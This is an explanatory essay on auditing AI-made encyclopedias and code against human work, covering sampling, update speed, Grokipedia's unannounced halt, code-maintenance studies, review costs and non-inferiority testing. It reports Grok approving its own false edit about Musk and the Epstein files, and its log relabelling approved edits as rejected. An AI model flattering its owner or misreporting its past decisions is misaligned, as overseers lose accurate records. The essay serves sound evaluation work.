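An auditor can measure correction and updating by checking the same random sample of entries again after six months. Drawing a new sample each time would add a lot of noise. With two separate samples of 300 entries and an error rate of about 10 percent, the margin of error on the change is almost five percentage points. If the auditor rechecks the same 300 entries and 6 percent of them have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the margin is under three points. The publisher must not learn which entries are in the sample. An auditor who finds a dangerous error, such as a lethal dose, should report it at once and remove that entry from the sample.

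The auditor can also measure how quickly a publisher updates entries after events with known dates, such as recent elections, company mergers and drug withdrawals. The auditor records the time between each event and the change to the text, then should report the share of entries updated within, say, a day, a month and six months. An average time would be misleading because it leaves out updates that never happen. If a publisher makes 40 of 100 needed updates within a day and ignores the rest, its average is still under a day.

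Another test is to report genuine errors through the form that ordinary readers use, and follow each report until the text changes, not just until the publisher approves the correction. A system that approved every suggestion would do well on this test, so the auditor also needs to look at what happened to bad suggestions. The auditor shouldn't submit false corrections to a public work, but can check bad suggestions from other people.

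Finally, the auditor should compare archived copies of entries with the current text. The auditor should also save a copy of the correction log at the start and compare it with the log later. If old decisions have changed without explanation, approval rates calculated from the log are unreliable. The auditor should run all the same tests on the human work, since its editors may also be slower than they claim.

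### Grokipedia's five-month halt

DiResta and Robertson carried out several of these tests on Grokipedia in the summer of 2026. Readers can't edit its articles directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change for Grok to review. A public log lists each suggestion as "in review", then as "approved" or "rejected", and finally as "implemented". Decisions were very fast at first, taking a median of about three minutes in the months after the launch.

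Grok also came to suggest most of the changes itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok's own suggestions had jumped in December 2025 and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. Some of its suggestions were wrong. On January 31, it suggested adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

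An auditor who had tested only response times in January would have rated Grokipedia's maintenance as far better than Wikipedia's. Some months later, one of the two researchers noticed that suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. To check whether Grok was just avoiding sensitive subjects, the researcher suggested adding the simple, well-documented fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other readers had already suggested it, some the day after the sale on June 12, and were still waiting.

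DiResta and Robertson then used the site's search suggestions to collect more than 300,000 of its more popular pages. Readers or Grok had suggested 225,496 edits to 34,519 of these pages, but the log showed no decisions from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and had not decided on any submitted later. In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still submitting about 216 a week, or only about 3,000 since the end of April, so most of the waiting suggestions were probably submitted before decisions stopped, even though a decision had typically taken minutes.

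Grok could still have been updating articles without using the queue. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no change to the main text of any of them. If those pages were a random sample, the rule of three would put the share of articles that had changed at no more than about 0.6 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the Internet Archive saves some pages more often than others. But it probably saves popular pages most often, and a publisher would be most likely to update those.

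A flood of spam doesn't seem to explain the halt. About 97 percent of the suggestions were labeled as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5 percent of those before the halt. The label is weak evidence that a suggestion was sound, but Grok had been handling the same kind of suggestions until April. Grok's own suggestions had also stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before its decisions stopped.

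The log had also changed. Each suggestion was attached to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on March 14 seems to have removed many of those passages. The system then changed the label on suggestions it had approved to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's earlier copy of the log lists ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch. The site now lists nine of them as rejected, although their content appears to be in the article. Grok's approval rate for the same decisions would therefore have been lower if calculated in August than in January. The researchers could discover this only because the Tow Center had saved its copy. The public feed it had used stopped working between mid-January and early March.

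xAI didn't announce the halt. Updates resumed in late September, after about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from September 30, said that Grok had begun to recheck some articles and process readers' suggestions again. In November, Adair still found that articles were often out of date. If 5 percent of Grokipedia's 6 million articles need a change each year, as in the invented case, about 125,000 would have gone out of date during the halt.

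Grok had been updating Grokipedia for months before the halt, so the halt is evidence about the institution that runs Grok, not about whether Grok can update an encyclopedia. Human reference works also stop being updated, and some small Wikipedias have had almost no active editors for years. But when one Wikipedia editor leaves, others can still correct articles. Once Grok stopped processing suggestions, Grokipedia's contributors could only submit more of them. This included the thirteen people who had made 42.6 percent of all the human suggestions, almost 40,000 in total.

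### Maintaining code that AI helped to write

There is more evidence about maintenance in software, where automated tests can often detect when a change has broken something. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

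AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.5-fold. The true effect is probably between 1.5-fold and the full doubling, because this adjustment would also remove any gains from better models and automated reviewers that helped everyone at once. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

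The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, didn't rise with the doubling. But in the backlog equation, a constant share of a larger output is still more work. Reverts per developer rose by about 40 percent, compared with 80 percent for all pull requests on the same estimate. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

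This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem, and a program can become harder to modify without anything visibly failing. He and his colleagues say their measures don't capture defects, outages or maintainability, and they can't rule out that quality suffered. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so they regard its gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

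#### When another person takes over the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested maintainability directly. Their two-phase experiment had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, each new participant received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

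People who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs averaged 8.49 and 8.44, respectively, on a ten-point scale of code quality. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that AI-assisted code is much harder to take over, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

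The study also took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used AI to complete lines or answer questions. A developer who accepts a few suggestions still knows the program, which may not be true of someone who asks an agent for a whole feature. The second group also made only one change to a small application, whereas many problems with code appear after dozens of changes.

More recent evidence from real projects is mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI coding tools. It found no broad decline in signs of code quality after the developers began using the tools. In a survey, however, the developers rated other people's AI-generated code as harder to maintain than their own. Only 25 people answered, and programmers may think the same about any code they didn't write.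 Still, AI-written code may be easier to maintain if you were there when the AI wrote it.

#### When an agent keeps changing the same program

Most coding tests give an agent a single problem in a program that people wrote. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead have agents keep working on code that includes their own earlier changes.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from the history of 68 real projects. In each task, AI agents have to turn an old version of a program into one that passes the tests of a later version. On average, the human developers had made 71 commits over 233 days to get from one version to the other. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

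The researchers looked for *regressions*, in which a change breaks something that used to work. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without one, while two Claude Opus models managed more than half. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. These results date from March, so current models would probably do better.

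Chen and colleagues also compared the style of the AI's successful solutions with the style of human solutions. Of the 20 models, 15 scored better than the humans more often than not on a program that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index, which penalises complicated logic. The index only predicts how hard code will be to change, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment in which someone changes the code.

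In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same task twice, once in code containing human developers' earlier changes and once in code containing the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The gap was 14 points when everything from the earlier tasks also had to keep working.

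The cause was mostly the agent's own earlier mistakes, which nobody had found and fixed. About two-thirds of the programs that agents inherited from themselves were failing earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all its tests and the next task wasn't already done, agents did at least as well as on the human code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents' code wasn't inherently hard to build on, which fits what Borg and colleagues found with people. But Pan and colleagues' tasks involved only three changes in a row, and an untidy design may take longer than that to cause trouble.

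A longer sequence can lower success much more. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites research by Deng and colleagues in which agents' pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent when the agents had to build on their own code. That research used 98 milestones from seven projects, an average of 14 consecutive milestones per project.

### What checking costs

Somebody has to find the errors before anyone can fix them, and this uses up part of the time that AI saves. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write an entry. With AI, the same person spends 20 minutes reviewing a draft and has to redo 30 percent of the entries from scratch. The average time per entry is then

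20 + 0.30 × 60 = 38 minutes

The person saves 22 minutes per entry, or 37 percent, although the AI wrote 70 percent of the finished entries and may have needed only seconds for each draft. In an eight-hour day, the person can finish between 12 and 13 entries instead of 8, however many drafts the AI produces. Demirer and colleagues found a similar bottleneck between writing code and releasing it.

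The saving is sensitive to both assumptions, as this table of minutes saved per entry shows.

| Review time | 10% redone | 30% redone | 50% redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| 20 minutes | 34 | 22 | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 14 | 2 | −10 |

In METR's study of merged code, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. If all those rejected changes had to be redone and each review took 40 minutes, using AI would have taken more time than it saved. But developers can often repair a rejected change instead of starting again, which takes less time. The auditor should measure both writing and checking time in the workplace, because people tend to forget the minutes they spend checking.

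The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, which becomes less likely as the number of drafts grows. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end.

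Together, these figures show that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that drew a human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were still trying but couldn't keep pace. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size. A company that reported only the number of merged pull requests would have missed all of this.

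In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects. As the amount of code grew, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and automated accounts received far fewer than human ones. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved or that fewer people understood it. A team that doesn't understand its program will struggle to repair it when the AI can't.

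To test for this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. A fairly small number of interviews would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen interviews have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. Nobody has yet shown that such interviews lead to better code, but they would give auditors evidence that test results can't.

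#### When one person saves time and another does the checking

When contributors to open-source projects save time by using AI, someone else, the maintainer, usually has to review the result. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, only one contribution in ten is usable, and maintainers could write the change themselves in 60 minutes. They would then spend 200 minutes on review for each contribution they accept, which is more than three times as long as writing it themselves.

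Some maintainers have begun to label such contributions "slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with this kind of label or title and found 1,786, written by 1,074 people. Until September 2025 there were at most 13 in any month, but the number reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that through July. Maintainers typically closed them within three days and rarely merged them.

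These pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for more than 40 percent of them. The problem could be much more widespread, because most maintainers who reject a poor contribution probably just close it. The labels aren't always reliable either. Some maintainers pointed to a concrete fault, such as a program that no longer compiled, but others said only that the code looked AI-generated. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in just 14 percent of cases, so maintainers often had to guess.

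### Whether AI can do the maintenance too

A publisher can respond to these problems by having AI do the reviewing and correcting too. If that works, the limit of 30,000 corrections a year in the invented case disappears. Some programmers already work this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and others who think people must stay involved at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code.

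Bug reports offer some support for the optimists. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. They had received a flood of AI-written reports, and fewer than 5 percent of all reports were real vulnerabilities. The share had recovered to about 16 percent by April, and by October curl's maintainer was describing the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

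Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, found a similar trend in 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. Among the reports involving AI that maintainers reached a decision on, the share they confirmed rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. Maintainers still rejected about 24 percent of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5 percent of other demonstrations. Better reports alone don't reduce maintainers' work, because a real bug takes longer to deal with than a false report they can dismiss.

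Finding errors in one's own work seems to be harder. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 real projects. Each agent received one request at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones, and worked on the code as it had left it. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results.

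On average, agents completed 95 percent of the requests when they did them singly, but only 51 percent of the series ended with a program that passed every test. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If each request has a 95 percent chance of success and the requests are independent, the chance of completing all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

That is close to the 39 percent of series that agents completed without a single failure. The rest of the 51 percent had errors that the agents happened to repair later. Such repairs were uncommon, since only 14 to 33 percent of failing tests ever passed again, depending on the model. A request that started from a broken program was about twice as likely to fail as one that started from a working program.

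The agents usually tested their own work before submitting it, but their tests often missed the mistakes in their code. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. When the agent was told that its last change had failed and was allowed to try once more, the share of completed series rose from 51 to 59 percent, but some of the repairs broke other parts of the program.

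These results may understate how well agents perform in real use, where a company can let its agents keep notes and customers will complain when a program stops working. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67 percent of the series, but there is no human score to compare this with, because the researchers kept only series in which the developers' own code passed every test. Human developers leave errors behind too, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many they would have left in the same conditions.

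An encyclopedia is harder to keep up to date than a program in one respect, because it has no tests that fail when an entry becomes outdated. When a mayor leaves office, an AI that maintains the encyclopedia has to learn of the change from an outside source and correctly decide which entries it affects.

An auditor can test the claim by giving the AI a private copy of some entries and letting it maintain them for six months or a year, without human help. In the invented case, suppose the copy has 1,000 entries and the auditor runs the test for a year. About 50 entries will need a change and 950 won't. Both groups matter:

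Net improvement = outdated entries corrected − correct entries damaged

If the AI corrects 80 percent of the 50 outdated entries, it fixes 40. If it also introduces an error into 2 percent of the other 950, it damages 19, and the net improvement is 21. Across 900,000 entries, the AI would make 36,000 corrections a year, more than the publisher's current 30,000. But it would also damage about 17,000 entries, so the number of faulty entries would grow by about 26,000 a year instead of 15,000. Even a low rate of damage matters, because most entries don't need changing in any given year.

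The damage rate could well be lower than 2 percent, particularly if the AI edits an entry only when it has a new source. The auditor should run the test once with the AI checking its own changes and once with an independent check, such as a different company's model or a small team of editors. If the results are much better with the independent check, the publisher has to include the cost of that check when comparing the AI with human work. The auditor should also switch the AI off for a week without warning the publisher's staff, and record how long it takes anyone to notice.

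## Reaching a verdict on replacement

The auditor of the invented reference works now has results on readership, errors, sources and maintenance. The AI work does better on some measures and worse on others, so the verdict depends on how the auditor uses them. The auditor can calculate one weighted index, list the measures separately in a table, or set minimum standards that the AI work must meet however large it is.

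To build an index, the auditor might divide the AI's result by the human's on measures where higher is better, so that 1 means parity. For critical errors, where lower is better, the auditor would divide the human figure by the AI figure.

| Measure | AI work | Human work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that people have read | 500,000 | 200,000 | 2.5 |
| Statements that their sources support | 75% | 72% | 1.04 |
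| Critical errors per 100 reads | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Needed corrections that the publisher can make | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |

The average of the four ratios is 1.10, so the AI work scores 10 percent higher, although its readers run into critical errors more than five times as often. If its publisher doubled the number of entries people read and kept the same rate of faults, the average would rise to 1.72.

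A stricter index multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root. The AI work then scores 0.75 and loses. But it would still win if people read just over eight times as many entries from it as from the human work. The stricter index penalizes a critical error more heavily, but enough volume can still offset it.

A table of separate measures lets a reader see the bad result beside the good one. A librarian and a hospital can also weigh the same results differently. But the table doesn't produce a decision, and a publisher can quote just the rows it likes.

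Minimum standards produce a decision, but a crude one. A system that narrowly misses a standard fails just like one that misses it badly, and a standard set too high can keep out a system that would do a lot of good. Minimum standards are still the best basis for deciding on replacement, as long as the auditor reserves them for faults that more output can't make up for. The other measures can go in the table. An index is more useful for following one system over time than for choosing between two.

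### What an index gains and hides

Governments had to combine quantity and quality long before AI, because nobody pays a market price for a court case or a lesson in a state school. Statisticians used to assume that a public service's output equalled its inputs. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (Patterson, 2009) explains that, under this assumption, productivity could never change, any increase in spending justified itself, and a technology that made a service cheaper appeared to reduce its output. An AI system that did a tax office's work for half the cost would therefore appear to halve the office's output.

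In 2003 the UK's National Statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the problem. Atkinson (2005), in *The Atkinson review*, recommended that statisticians measure output directly and adjust it for quality, crediting a service only with its own contribution to the outcome. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) still follows his principles. ONS's *National Statistician’s independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) treats a 1 percent rise in quality as equivalent to a 1 percent rise in output, which amounts to

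Quality-adjusted output = quantity × quality

The review gives the example of a factory that makes one good brick in one period and two broken ones in the next. The count doubles, but output falls to zero because nobody would pay for broken bricks. An index that measures output this way can fall while the count rises, which is a big improvement on counting alone.

The choice of method also greatly affects the result. According to Patterson, the improvements that followed Atkinson's report added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to government output growth between 1995 and 2005. Most of that seems to have come from better counting, since the national accounts then adjusted only education for quality. That adjustment was a fixed rise of a quarter of a percent a year, based on past exam results in England, so measured quality would have risen even in a year when schools got worse.

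Counting can mislead when a service changes. In 2013 the UK began replacing six welfare benefits with one, Universal Credit, which merged several case files into one. The ONS estimated that a count of files could have shown productivity falling by up to 86 percent because of this reform, which was meant to remove duplicated work. The ONS suspended the measure in 2018, and its 2025 review recommended weighting files by the amount of benefit they deliver.

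An index also needs weights to combine different services, and the ONS mostly uses their costs. This undervalues prevention, because a cheap programme that helps people stop smoking gets much less weight than the expensive cancer operations it prevents. Successful prevention can therefore look like lower output. The ONS proposes to value some preventive services by what they save. A programme that lowers a person's chance of needing a £20,000 operation by two percentage points would count as £400 of output, even if it cost £100.

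The ONS measures the quality of criminal courts by how quickly cases finish and how often offenders commit further crimes. It used to weight the two equally, but the 2025 review moved to 60 percent for speed and 40 percent for reoffending because two of the five purposes of sentencing in English law concern reoffending. If the reoffending measure improves by 10 percent and the speed measure worsens by 8 percent, quality rises by 1 percent under the old weights and falls by 0.8 percent under the new ones. The ONS explained its choice, unlike the publishers of most indexes, but someone who saw only the total wouldn't know that a decision about sentencing law had turned a rise into a fall.

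Totals also hide variation between services. *Managing demand and productivity* (Farias Arias, 2025) presents provisional ONS figures showing that the productivity of UK public services fell by 4.1 percent between 2019 and 2022. Over the same period, productivity rose by 16.2 percent in social security administration and fell by 11.5 percent in public order and safety.

Statisticians disagree about whether the gains are worth these problems. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023), the European accounting rules of 2010 rejected quality adjustment because it made countries hard to compare, while the United Nations rules permitted it. The UK has since decided to restore quality adjustments to its national accounts. Atkinson himself was cautious about totals. His principles, which ONS reprinted with its review, call for independent evidence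 to corroborate productivity figures, explicit margins of error and recognition of what is lost in "reducing productivity to a single number".

### Testing against a minimum standard

Suppose the auditor wants a minimum standard for critical errors. If the AI work passes whenever there is no statistically significant difference between the two works, a publisher could get it to pass by checking very few entries, because a small sample rarely reveals a significant difference.

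Drug regulators have a better method, called *non-inferiority testing*. The sponsor of a new treatment must prove that it isn't worse than the existing one by more than an acceptable amount. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how the method works.

The auditor first sets the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable shortfall against the human comparator. The human work has a critical error rate of 0.5 percent, so a margin of 0.5 percentage points puts the limit for the AI work at 1.0 percent. The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing any results, because someone who already knows the results can pick a margin that gives the answer they want.

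There is no formula for the right margin. The European regulator, the EMA, says sponsors must justify it case by case, on clinical and statistical grounds. The FDA caps it at the whole benefit of the existing treatment and usually expects a new drug to preserve a good part of that benefit. For a reference work, the auditor can at least spell out what the margin would permit. If people read a million entries a month, a margin of half a percentage point would permit up to 5,000 more readings a month of entries with a critical error.

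Next, the auditor draws a sample in proportion to how often people read each entry, counts the critical errors and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate. The AI work passes if this limit is below 1.0 percent. An observed rate below 1.0 percent isn't enough, because a lucky sample could produce that.

The sample must be large enough to give a good system a fair chance. If the AI work's true rate were 0.5 percent, the same as the human work's, the usual approximation for an 80 percent chance of passing is

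n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,230 entries

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit, and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance. The 0.005 at the end is the margin. Drug regulators usually want a stricter 97.5 percent limit, which raises the number to about 1,560.

The approximation is somewhat optimistic when errors are this rare. An exact calculation at the 95 percent level gives a sample of about 1,940 entries, of which no more than 12 may have a critical error. With 9 errors, the observed rate is 0.46 percent and the upper limit is about 0.8 percent, so the work passes. With 13, the observed rate is 0.67 percent, but the work fails because the upper limit is almost 1.1 percent.

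If a system is slightly worse than the human work, proving that it is still within the margin takes far more checks. At a true rate of 0.75 percent, the approximation gives about 7,400 checks. These numbers also treat the human rate of 0.5 percent as known. If the auditor has to estimate that rate too, the 1,230 becomes about 2,460 entries from each work.

The FDA warns that when a trial finds no difference between two drugs, both may have worked or neither may have. Similarly, two works can look equally good in an audit because the checkers missed the errors in both. The auditor can guard against this by slipping copies of entries with known errors into the checkers' pile and counting how many they catch.

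Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't mean being as good. In one of the FDA's scenarios, a new drug is demonstrably worse than the old one but still passes because the difference is within the allowed margin. A publisher whose AI work passed could say that it was not unacceptably worse than human work on critical errors, but couldn't claim on that basis that it was equally good.

### The verdict on the invented work

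Suppose the auditor required in advance that the critical error rate be no higher than 1.0 percent, both overall and among the most-read entries, and that the backlog of corrections not grow.

| Measure | AI work | Human work | Minimum standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that people have read | 500,000 | 200,000 | None | AI leads |
| Support rate over all statements | 75% | 72% | None | AI leads slightly |
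| Support rate over cited statements | 83% | 90% | None | Human leads |
| Minor and major errors per 100 reads | 46 | 68 | None | AI leads |
| Critical error rate, weighted by use | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% | AI fails |
| Critical error rate, most-read entries | 2% | Not measured | 1.0% | AI fails |
| Backlog after three years | 45,000 | None | No growth | AI fails |

The AI work covers more of what people look up and has fewer small mistakes. Its lead in overall support is within the margin of error. It clearly fails on critical errors, because its true rate is estimated at 1.3 to 4.3 percent and even the lower end is above the limit.

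The result for the most-read entries is less certain because it rests on six errors in 300 entries, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. The work fails that standard because it hasn't been shown to meet it, and a larger sample could reverse the result. Still, the six errors show that dangerous errors aren't confined to entries nobody opens.

The AI work may therefore extend the human work, if people review its entries first, but there isn't evidence that it can replace the human work. The human editors can keep 240,000 entries up to date and have 200,000, so they could take on up to 40,000 more without hiring anyone for maintenance. Reviewing those entries beforehand and rewriting the bad ones would take about 25,000 hours at the 38 minutes per entry estimated earlier, or roughly a year's work for 13 people. The human work would then have 20 percent more entries,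 and human editors would still be in charge of it.

The AI publisher could also improve its position by keeping fewer entries. It can maintain 600,000, so withdrawing 300,000 of the 400,000 that nobody has read would stop the backlog from growing. The output count would fall by a third, but every entry that anyone has read would remain. The publisher would still have to fix the critical errors in popular entries before applying again.

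### A trial with a delayed outcome

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening was a real test of this kind. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, AI sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or double reading.

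AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in the first results, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and found 29 percent more cancers, without more false alarms. The workload figure alone would have been almost no evidence that the change was safe. A hospital could cut its reading by 50 percent, more than the AI did, by dropping the second radiologist for every mammogram.

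Detection is better evidence, but screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore chose *interval cancers* as their main outcome, which took two years to measure. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after the screening found nothing. A missed tumour may show up this way later, regardless of the workload figures at the time.

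The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent, so the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

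The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.2, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, since a difference this size could easily be due to chance. The AuntMinnieEurope headline has the direction wrong, because the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers.

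The trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's work. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show whether screening would work without radiologists. Within those limits, it is far stronger evidence than a count, because the researchers randomly assigned people to each kind of screening and measured the human comparator the same way as the AI.

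The Swedish study's margin was also much tighter than the one in the invented case, where a margin of half a percentage point on a rate of 0.5 percent let critical errors double, and the AI work still failed. A 20 percent margin would lower that case's limit to 0.6 percent, which would take about 31,000 entries to test. The Swedish researchers could use a tight margin because they had more than 100,000 participants and a national screening programme to recruit them from.

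### When correctness is settled

The right measures depend on the field. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. This settles whether the proof is correct, so an auditor doesn't need to draw a sample or grade errors by severity. There is better evidence that machine-checked proofs are correct than there is for most proofs human mathematicians publish, which no program has checked.

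In mathematics, the debate has shifted to the purpose of proofs. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas. But they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and think AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

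The medallists describe a change similar to what happened to long encyclopedias. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems goes up without the understanding that used to come with it. The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems that a model might now solve first.

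The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some prominent mathematicians disagree with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that one can learn a lot from a problem without solving it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. He objects that mathematicians have always differed about their goal. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. He counts himself among those whose priorities the declaration seems to treat as wrong.

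Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one person can fully absorb. It would therefore not be new if a group of people had to work together to interpret an AI's proof.

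An audit can measure understanding separately from answers, for instance by asking how many mathematicians can explain an argument without help, whether later work uses its methods and how soon it reaches a graduate course. It can't settle how much understanding matters compared with answers. An engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can accept the checked proof, but a university that wants to replace its mathematics department needs to consider these measures too, because teaching people to understand mathematics is a large part of what the department does. AI may also do well on them, since a model that finds a proof might help to explain it, but counting the theorems it has proved doesn't measure this.

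### Objections to auditing

Auditing 1,940 entries costs $388,000 if two experts each spend an hour on every entry and charge $100 an hour. That is a lot for a small publisher, though it comes to 43 cents per entry for a work of 900,000 entries. A bad system costs less to test because the AI work fails at its thirteenth critical error and the auditor can stop there. At an error rate of 2.8 percent, that would happen after about 460 entries and $93,000.

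Many uses don't justify even that. A company that has AI draft internal memos, which staff read and correct anyway, can learn enough from a few dozen memos. The expense is easier to justify when an organisation plans to dismiss the people who could take the work back if the system proved unreliable.

Another complaint, largely true, is that AI has to pass tests that human institutions have never taken. The ONS has spent two decades improving its measures and still assumes that output equals inputs for about a third of UK public services. Few publishers know their own critical error rate. But this is a reason to measure human work as well as AI work, and AI may well benefit from the comparison. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists together missed about a quarter of the cancers, so the AI-supported sensitivity of 80.5 percent looks better than it would against a standard of perfection. If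 the human work in the invented case had had an error rate of 3 percent, the same margin would have put the limit at 3.5 percent, and the AI work's 2.8 percent would have been within it, though proving this might have required a larger sample.

Critics can also object to any set of weights. Weale (2007), in *Following the Atkinson Review*, warned that the value of different services is hard to establish without market prices. Nobody pays separately for an encyclopedia's accuracy about mushrooms. Minimum standards reduce the problem, but someone still has to decide that the limit is 1.0 percent and not 0.6. The auditor can publish the reasons for each standard and say whether other reasonable standards would change the verdict. In the invented case they wouldn't, because the AI work would fail with any limit below 1.3 percent and would probably fail with one of 2 percent. If a slight change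 in a weight would reverse the verdict, it is better to report a tie.

The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity* cautions that quality adjustment can give a service too much credit. Pupils' exam results, for example, depend on their families as well as their schools. An AI work that adapts human entries poses the same problem, since some of the quality the auditor measures comes from the people who wrote the originals.

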